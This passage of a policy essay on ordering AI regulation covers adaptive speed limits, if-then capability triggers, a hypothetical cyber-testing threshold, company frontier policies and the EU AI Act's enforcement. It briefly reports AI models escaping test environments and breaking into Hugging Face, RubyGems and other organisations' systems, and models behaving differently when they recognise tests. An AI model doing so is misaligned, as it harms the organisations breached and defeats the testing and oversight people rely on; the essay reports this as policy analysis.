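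The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is. The firm may ignore part of the harm if the technology proves dangerous, or receive an outsized share of the gains if the technology proves beneficial. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the firm weighs harms and gains, or what private information it will discover. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

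They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator first works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself. At each date t, it chooses the level ℓ(t) to maximise the expected discounted benefit to society, using the information available by then. It then caps the firm at that level. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it.

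Suppose a regulator allows a new diagnostic system in ten hospitals. If neither the hospitals nor outside researchers find a serious problem, the regulator raises the limit to fifty the next year. If they find one, the limit stays at ten. In the model, the ten hospitals cannot remove the system, so the regulator can only stop it from spreading to others.

The cap works because the firm is more tolerant of risk than society is. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than having the regulator control the technology directly. If the firm knows more, it stays below the cap when it judges that waiting for news is better than pressing ahead. Society, being more cautious, would then want it to wait too. Society therefore does at least as well as it would under the regulator's direct control.

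Other rules can offer the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that only the speed limit is also time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. This matters because a firm that expects the rule to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new one.

To give the same guarantee, another rule must use the same cap and must not penalise the firm overall for reaching it. Otherwise the penalty might hold back a technology that turned out to be good. A rule could still charge the firm at low levels and refund the money if it continued to the cap. But the refund would encourage the firm to continue even after bad news, so once the firm was partway there, the regulator would want to change the rule to remove that incentive. A plain cap avoids this problem.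 The proof that no other rule both gives the guarantee and avoids the problem assumes a finite number of possible technology levels.

The guarantee holds when the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but not when it misjudges society's interests. To set the cap, the regulator has to estimate the benefits, the harm and the initial probability that the technology is dangerous. If it greatly overestimates the danger, it may hold back a useful technology for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They also say AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action.

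An adaptive speed limit differs from the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, which impose duties on developers without capping how quickly they may scale up. It could also give people time to make a dangerous technology safer, for instance through safety research or new institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if waiting does this.

### What this implies for the order of regulation

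These models suggest that governments should be more willing to allow AI uses and learn from them when the uses are reversible, and more cautious about irreversible steps in frontier development. A government might begin regulating reversible uses with monitoring and the power to stop harmful systems, while requiring tests or limits before a developer publishes a powerful model. This is an inference with important exceptions, as none of the models includes a legislature choosing between a hiring law and a frontier law.

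Acemoglu and Lensman warn that it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans, by contrast, thinks a short trial in schools might show students losing motivation but miss the later benefits of personalised teaching, and so delay a technology that was not harmful. Both could be right. If the harm is hard to detect in a trial and adoption is hard to reverse, a government has no good way to learn, and starting with a few schools may be the least risky choice. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) also recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

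Some frontier activities, such as offering a model only from the developer's own servers, are largely reversible. Whether a developer publishes a model or hosts it may therefore matter more than whether a rule formally covers development or use.

Reversibility also has a narrower meaning in these models than in ordinary speech, because the government can prevent further damage by stopping but can't undo past damage. In the worked example, it accepts an expected 1.4 of damage in the first period in exchange for a benefit of 1 and some information. Adding benefit and damage together also hides who receives each. If AI in hiring turns out to be biased, employers may have received most of the benefit and rejected applicants most of the damage.

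Learning through use works only if people report harm. *Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2026) studies a potentially harmful product whose users learn from one another's experience. It finds that full transparency is best for everyone when people learn only by observing harm to others, even though transparency could backfire because early users who avoid harm leave later users with less to learn from. This supports early incident reporting for both AI uses and frontier models.

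### Rival states, lobbying and imperfect tests

The three economic models of AI each include only one government, so they leave out competition between states. In the worked example, a country that waits while another adopts first could learn from the other's experience and expect a value of 0.585, compared with 0.185 if it goes first, so each country would prefer the other to take the risk. Gans notes that this kind of learning from others tends to leave the world with too little experimentation. Waiting offers much less protection against harms that cross borders, such as an engineered pathogen. The cautious country could suffer the damage without having received any of the benefit.

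If being first in an AI race brings a lasting military or commercial advantage, a country that slows down loses more than the models assume. That weakens the case for one country to slow down alone, but not the case for several countries to agree on a limit.

The models assume that a government will stop a harmful use as soon as it learns of the harm, if stopping is technically possible. In practice, adoption is harder to reverse because companies that profit from a product may lobby to keep it and customers may depend on it. In the worked example, a 20 percent chance that a harmful use would continue is enough to make immediate adoption a losing choice.

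Poor monitoring has the same effect, because a government can't stop a harm it hasn't noticed. With those numbers, it must detect and stop about 80 percent of harmful uses for early adoption to be worthwhile. New York City's enforcement of its hiring-tool law gives little confidence that regulators can do this, although the city's agency missed possible breaches of an audit law, not proven cases of discrimination.

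Tests can pass a harmful system or reject a safe one, but Gans's model includes only the first error. If the laboratory test in the example also rejected about a fifth of safe systems, waiting for it would have no value.

If AI models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, a test that catches half of harmful cases on paper may catch far fewer in practice. If it catches less than about 38 percent, a government relying on it should not adopt the technology even after a clean result.

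## Can rules be written now and take effect only when a capability appears?

A legislature can pass a rule on frontier models today and postpone most of its burden by including a trigger, a condition that a model must meet before a duty takes effect. If no model ever meets it, developers pay for little more than some testing.

This idea took shape in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. People who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will appear can accept the same commitment. Those who expect such models next year expect the safeguards to start then, while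 those who never expect them think the only cost will be testing.

The seventeen academics who asked for strong evidence in 2024 similarly proposed a "blueprint" that matched possible conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments.

A trigger also makes it less necessary to choose which rules come first. One act could contain hiring rules that apply at once and frontier duties that apply only when the trigger is met. The legislature would then adopt both together and apply them in stages, though it would still have to find the time to write both.

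A capability trigger would add little to hiring rules. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were much better suited to a small number of preventable catastrophes than to risks that build up over many smaller incidents. Discrimination by hiring tools is a risk of the second kind, and a legislature doesn't need to wait for a new capability before addressing it.

### The parts of a conditional rule

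Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers a commitment a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent, but leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

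Nobody can run that experiment, so testers have to measure something easier. One method is to have a human expert play the part of a future AI model and advise novices by text message while they attempt a harmless task. This shows where novices get stuck, and testers can then ask a real model about those steps. The simplest tests ask a model questions about biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

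The rule must also specify who measures capabilities. Karnofsky expected the system to depend eventually on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives an example of what can go wrong without them. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard after tuning it for conversational style, and the model it released was substantially different. A law would have to ensure that testers receive the same model that people will use.

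In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

A legislature could write such a duty broadly or in detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that detailed rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles, supervising developers closely, and adding detail as regulators learn. A conditional rule could combine a precise trigger with a broad duty, so developers would know when the duty starts even though nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best.

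Karnofsky's example has no end date. He describes an escape clause for voluntary commitments, under which a company may stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. An end date in a law would instead force legislators to reconsider a threshold they had written for older models, but it would also give opponents a fixed date on which to end the rule.

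### A cyber threshold, from test to duty

Suppose a legislature is worried about models that can break into an organisation's computer network without expert help. It might write a law that works as follows.

1. Every developer whose training run exceeds a compute threshold gives its model a cheap screening test, such as finding planted flaws in small programs. A model that does badly needs no further testing.
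2. A government laboratory connects any other model to good hacking tools and sets it loose on 20 sealed copies of office networks. The laboratory counts how many the model takes over completely. The threshold is 40 percent.
3. If the model meets the threshold, the developer may offer it only to approved defenders for 90 days, so that software makers and hospital security teams can use it to find and repair flaws. The developer must also protect the model from theft.
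4. During those 90 days, outside testers try to get the model to help with an attack. The developer may release it generally once they reliably fail.
5. The threshold expires after two years unless the legislature renews it with new test networks.

The third step differs from Karnofsky's biological example because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a weapon, but a security team has to know how someone could break in.

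The phrase "40 percent" leaves open how the law should treat uncertainty in a model's score. A model that takes over 8 of the 20 networks has scored 40 percent, but with so few networks, luck could have raised or lowered its score considerably. The law could handle this in at least three ways. The table uses the conventional 95 percent confidence level and treats the networks as equally hard and independent of one another.

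| Wording of the trigger | Networks the model must take over before the duty begins |
|---|---|
| The duty applies if tests prove a success rate of at least 40 percent | 13 of 20 |
| The duty applies if the model succeeds in at least 40 percent of the tests | 8 of 20 |
| The duty applies unless tests rule out a success rate of 40 percent | 4 of 20 |

A model that took over six networks would face restrictions under the last wording and none under the other two. The argument about how much evidence to require therefore takes place in the drafting of a single clause, where few voters will notice it. Testing on more networks would narrow the gap. With 200, the duty would begin at a score of about 35 percent under the strictest wording and 46 percent under the most lenient, but someone would have to build 200 realistic networks. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and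 may behave differently, which a larger test would not fix.

### Choosing a trigger

A capability test is one possible trigger. The alternatives differ mainly in how early they give a signal and how closely that signal corresponds to the danger.

| Trigger | When the signal arrives | Main weakness | Most suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Size is a rough guide to danger | Registering and testing the model |
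| Spending | Before or during development | A cheaper rival may catch up | Supervision of the company |
| Capability test | After training, ideally before release | People dispute the tests, and the tests age | Safeguards and limits on release |
| Real incident | After some harm | The first incident may be the catastrophe | Emergency limits and a review of the rules |
| Observed economic effect | Months or years after people adopt the technology | Statistics lag behind events | Help for workers who lose their jobs |

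California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows how quickly a spending trigger can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Winter and Bullock recount, the legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure covers only one training run, so the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, based on a company's whole research budget, might have stayed useful longer.

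Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models and update the definition, because amending a law can take many months. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power. The cost limit in SB 1047 was probably there to reassure startups that the law would not apply to them, and an agency that can change the definition at will can't reassure them in the same way.

Capability tests also become outdated. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was meant to be difficult when researchers introduced it in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and many frontier models have since clustered in the high 80s, according to Sarma and colleagues. A legal threshold of 80 percent set in 2020 would soon have covered most frontier models without distinguishing between them.

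Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. They would tie security measures mainly to demonstrated capabilities. In their view, a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern "when it exists, not when it is commercially available". Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Officials should also ask whether the capability changes anything in practice, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders.

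For policies on jobs and training, Sarma and colleagues would wait for observed effects, such as falling wages or job losses. Those effects usually develop over years, so a government can adjust its response. But it has to start preparing earlier, because a retraining programme or better unemployment insurance can take years to set up. They also warn that if AI automated a wide range of office work at once, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

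This is a sensible way to sort policies, though it rests on argument and hasn't been tried in practice. It also leaves out harms such as biased hiring, which are neither a new capability nor a change in the labour market. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.

A law can also use several triggers in sequence. In the cyber example, the law uses computation to select which models to test, then uses the test result to determine whether restrictions apply.

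### Should the response be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers that make officials reconsider their assumptions, rather than triggers that start a response automatically. Their examples include an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that none of them changed policy dramatically. They argue that people find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, and then disagree about what it means when a model reaches it.

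The same history could support the opposite conclusion. No law required governments to act when a model passed a professional exam, so their inaction is weak evidence of how an automatic duty would have worked. It may even be a reason to have one, since a milestone tends to look less alarming once it has arrived. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if, among other things, a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since met or nearly met all the conditions, so the post concludes that companies should pause.

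Such a list is easy to write in hindsight, though, and people in 2020 might have chosen different warning signs. "Appears to deceive people" would be a very poor legal trigger, because it could cover anything from a staged laboratory exercise to a serious attempt at sabotage. An automatic response makes most sense where the test is specific and the duty is fairly light or temporary, like the 90-day restriction in the cyber example, but someone needs to judge the circumstances before a model is banned for a long time.

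### Building the capacity first

Either kind of trigger needs officials who can understand the test. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They favour if-then rules as one form of flexible regulation, but put more emphasis on the people and information a government would need to apply them.

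One argument starts from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows which risks will matter or which rules will work. But a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so if it waits until the danger is obvious, it will probably start too late. Guessing at the right rules early can also fail. In 1992 Congress passed a law to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

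They recommend that governments:

- require developers to report safety results confidentially to an agency and publish less sensitive information, with independent audits later;
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even where no one has broken a law;
- share information between agencies and with allied countries;
- pay for more testing, inside government and by independent organisations;
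- set voluntary security standards to protect models from theft.

The burden on developers could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

They are much less careful about the cost to taxpayers. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and political effort on preparation, and argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worthwhile. Yet they reject a similar argument from supporters of strict precaution, who say that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies almost any restriction. As Sarma and colleagues explain, if a catastrophe is bad enough, a small chance of preventing it can justify almost any expense, so this reasoning can't help a government decide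 which preparations to make first. Political effort is also limited, and legislators who put it into a testing laboratory have less left for enforcing a hiring law.

The weaker version of their case is persuasive. A testing laboratory would be useful whether the legislature later chose strict rules or none. Without one, the government would have to rely on developers to report that their own models had reached the capability that triggers the rules.

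### What companies have done with their thresholds

AI companies have applied capability triggers to themselves for several years. By 2024, three leading developers had published such triggers, as Karnofsky describes. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk was "critical". Anthropic linked each capability threshold to stricter security and safeguards against misuse, and promised to pause if these weren't ready. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required.

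In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced extra biological safeguards when they could not rule out a danger. This followed the strictest wording in the table of cyber triggers and was the buffer Karnofsky had recommended. It shows that a company will sometimes accept a trigger that requires safeguards while the danger is still uncertain, at least when those safeguards don't stop it from selling the model.

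In November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus of 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

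Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. The company had admitted eight days earlier that it noticed a past acceleration of this kind only after it happened.

Even the observed figures were hard to interpret. In August Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. No measurement of research progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

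Outsiders have even less chance of checking a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because the evidence might help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation. A regulator enforcing a law triggered by expected capability would need the power to demand the forecasts and the skill to question them.

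The consequences of meeting the threshold were also modest. According to Zinner, Anthropic planned to record its critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, improve its security and publish reports for outside review. It recommended the most demanding measures for the whole industry but could not "commit to following" them alone. These plans are looser than the promise to pause that it had made by 2024. A company can rewrite its policy before a model reaches the threshold, which illustrates why Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

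Anthropic did later pause the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models internally, where they could continue to speed up its research.

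### One limit for every developer

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted Anthropic's first prospectus to mean that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development with a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The plan resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, except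 that the companies would set the limits themselves.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or part of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If the passage has N such pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models until the agreed safeguards are ready.

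The measure produces a single number and doesn't require anyone to build test networks or recruit novices. For a fair comparison, the companies would need to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and adjust for differences in how their models divide words.

But better prediction is only one way to make a model more capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

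A limit on perplexity might even encourage developers to rely more on this kind of training, which would change how they build models without making the models safer. Perplexity also has no direct connection to any particular harm, so it would be hard to justify starting a safeguard at one value rather than another. It might still serve as an early trigger for further testing, as training computation does in the cyber example, and the test results would then determine which safeguards the developer must add.

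## What happened where one law covered both?

The European Union, South Korea and Canada have each tried to regulate AI uses and frontier development in one law. The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, South Korea's law took effect on a single day with very light penalties, and Canada's bill never passed.

### How a law on uses gained a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. A system's risk level depended mainly on its intended use. Software that ranked job applicants fitted this scheme more easily than a model that could also write poems and find software flaws, because the model's developer had not chosen a particular use.

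By late 2023, when the Parliament and the member states' governments were negotiating the final text, ChatGPT had made this gap hard to ignore. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that the entire law was at risk because France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models. An unnamed Parliament official called the three countries' position "a declaration of war".

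The three governments set out that position in a joint paper. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, describes their view that the risks lay in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to publish information about their models' abilities and limits and to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Perault later made a similar argument in the United States. France and Germany also had promising model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which stood to gain from lighter rules.

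The negotiators reached a compromise that December. Developers of general-purpose models would have binding duties, and the Commission could fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of their turnover, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The three governments had failed to keep binding rules for models out of the law, but they did get a code of practice that developers could rely on to show that they complied, and a first year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine developers.

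### The timetable before and after the amendment

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with different starting dates for its rules. In 2026 the EU postponed some of those dates and added a new ban.

| Rules | Starting date in the 2024 Act | Starting date now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
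| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

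The original timetable already put the model duties a year ahead of the duties for hiring tools, but the Commission's power to enforce the model duties would have begun on the same day as the hiring duties, 2 August 2026. Although the law began as a scheme for regulating uses, under the amendment the Commission's power to enforce the model duties begins 16 months before the hiring duties apply and two years before the rules on medical devices do.

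In the example of the three firms, the model's developer can already be fined for inadequate documentation or, if its model is among the most advanced, for weak security. The software firm and the retailer have no high-risk duties yet and are subject only to some broader rules. For instance, the retailer may not use AI to read its employees' emotions, and if the software firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it must make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

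The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Sources differ on the adoption date. The research service's timeline of the AI Act gives 29 May, but the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records the Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the duties for hiring tools would have begun.

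The Commission had originally proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. This condition depended on the regulators' preparations, not on what any model could do. The Parliament and the Council dropped it and kept the final date. Companies therefore know when their duties begin, but they can't be sure that the standards will exist by then.

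### Why the model rules were ready first

The AI Act describes the duties for high-risk systems, such as using good data and keeping risks low, in general terms. It relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. If a company follows such a standard, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the two bodies are still working on the rest.

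The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on the code of practice, which came out in July 2025, shortly before the duties for those models began. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The code is legally weaker than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance, but it was enough for the Commission to begin supervising developers.

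Late standards therefore seem to explain only part of the delay to the high-risk rules. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, made this point about the Commission's proposal in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*. She noted that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. But the law could not work without national authorities to enforce it, so she considered the member states' delays "an even more substantial factor".

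The rules on AI uses depended on 27 governments being ready, while the model rules depended on one office in Brussels. Each government had to set up a single contact point for market surveillance and notify the Commission of it by August 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

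The amendment's preamble cites both reasons, late standards and late authorities, and says that together they had made compliance cost more than expected. There was also political pressure. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry, and large technology companies lobbied for more time.

One advantage of the resulting order is that makers of hiring tools can already get the documentation they will need from model developers.

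### Did the amendment only buy time?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU responded to a design problem by changing dates. The standards are meant to work in fields as different as health care, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may be almost useless in another. Some products need an outside body to assess them under several laws at once, and few bodies are qualified to do so. Raposo concludes that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", which favours companies that can afford plenty of lawyers.

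The amendment did make some substantive changes. It softened a duty to make staff competent in using AI, let more small companies use a simpler way of managing quality, and moved most rules on AI in machinery into the law on machinery. It also added the ban on AI systems for sexual images, which Raposo praises for closing a gap. The first standard has appeared since she wrote, but it covers how a company organises its work, and her main complaint still holds for the unfinished standards. She gives a good reason to write separate rules for medicine and policing, but no reason to regulate either before or after frontier models.

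Other critics were more concerned about the people the postponed rules were supposed to protect. The AI Act generally doesn't apply its high-risk duties to systems that were on the market before those duties began, unless their makers change them significantly. Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. Postponing the duties therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

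In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports Caroli's warning that a hiring tool sold before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to rush risky systems onto the market before that date. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems because companies would otherwise have the most duties for them.

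They made these comments in April 2026, before the EU adopted the amendment, but the amendment's preamble confirms the exemption and describes it broadly. A company that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. If the software firm sold its CV-ranking tool to one customer in November 2027, it could sell the identical tool to the retailer in 2031 without doing the risk assessment that a competitor's newer tool would need.

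Few software firms leave a product unchanged for four years. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, and developers release better models every few months, so the exemption is unlikely to cover most hiring tools forever. But it could encourage a firm to keep an old model to avoid the duties, which would be bad for applicants if the newer model were fairer.

In the meantime, applicants can rely on European discrimination and data protection law, but not on the AI Act's preventive duties.

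### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers' cooperation, even though their duties had begun a year earlier. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* noted that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, without naming specific sources. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a new model. Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A spokesperson said the Commission would, if necessary, secure access to Mythos once its powers began.

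The Commission's AI Office started enforcing the model duties on 2 August. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The software firm in the hiring example could use the second channel to complain about a developer that withheld documentation.

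On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models that may pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

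The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes two of them. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

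Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that OpenAI had failed to file a report the AI Act required on an earlier incident in May. Its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

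In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement reported so far consists of questions and warnings, not fines or recalls.

The reach of these powers is also unclear, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission told Soares that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run and last until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

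This uncertainty comes partly from the law's history. The EU added its model rules to an existing bill about products, and some of the worst harms from a frontier model may occur before there is a product. A separate frontier law could have avoided the problem by covering companies or training runs directly. But if the three governments had kept binding model rules out of the AI Act in 2023, the Commission would have had none to enforce when the incidents happened and would have been asking for new legislation during them.

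The AI Office also has limited staff. Before it received its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Omnibus has since made the office also supervise many AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Arbel and colleagues hoped for this kind of shared supervision, but it could overstretch the office, as their critics would expect. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

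### South Korea started both on the same day

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Assembly voted two years after ChatGPT's release, so it did not have to add frontier models to a nearly finished law. The Act's full title mentions both the development of AI and the creation of trust, and much of the text deals with support for the industry, including research and data centres.

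The Act regulates "high-impact" AI used in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems must manage their risks, arrange human oversight, keep records, and be able to explain the results as far as technically possible. The Act also covers frontier models, with the same compute threshold as California and New York, 10²⁶ operations. Developers of systems above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor it for safety incidents.

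These duties resemble the EU's, but the penalties are lighter. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on training models. The government can fine a developer for neglecting its risk assessment only after ordering it to comply. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the law, also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

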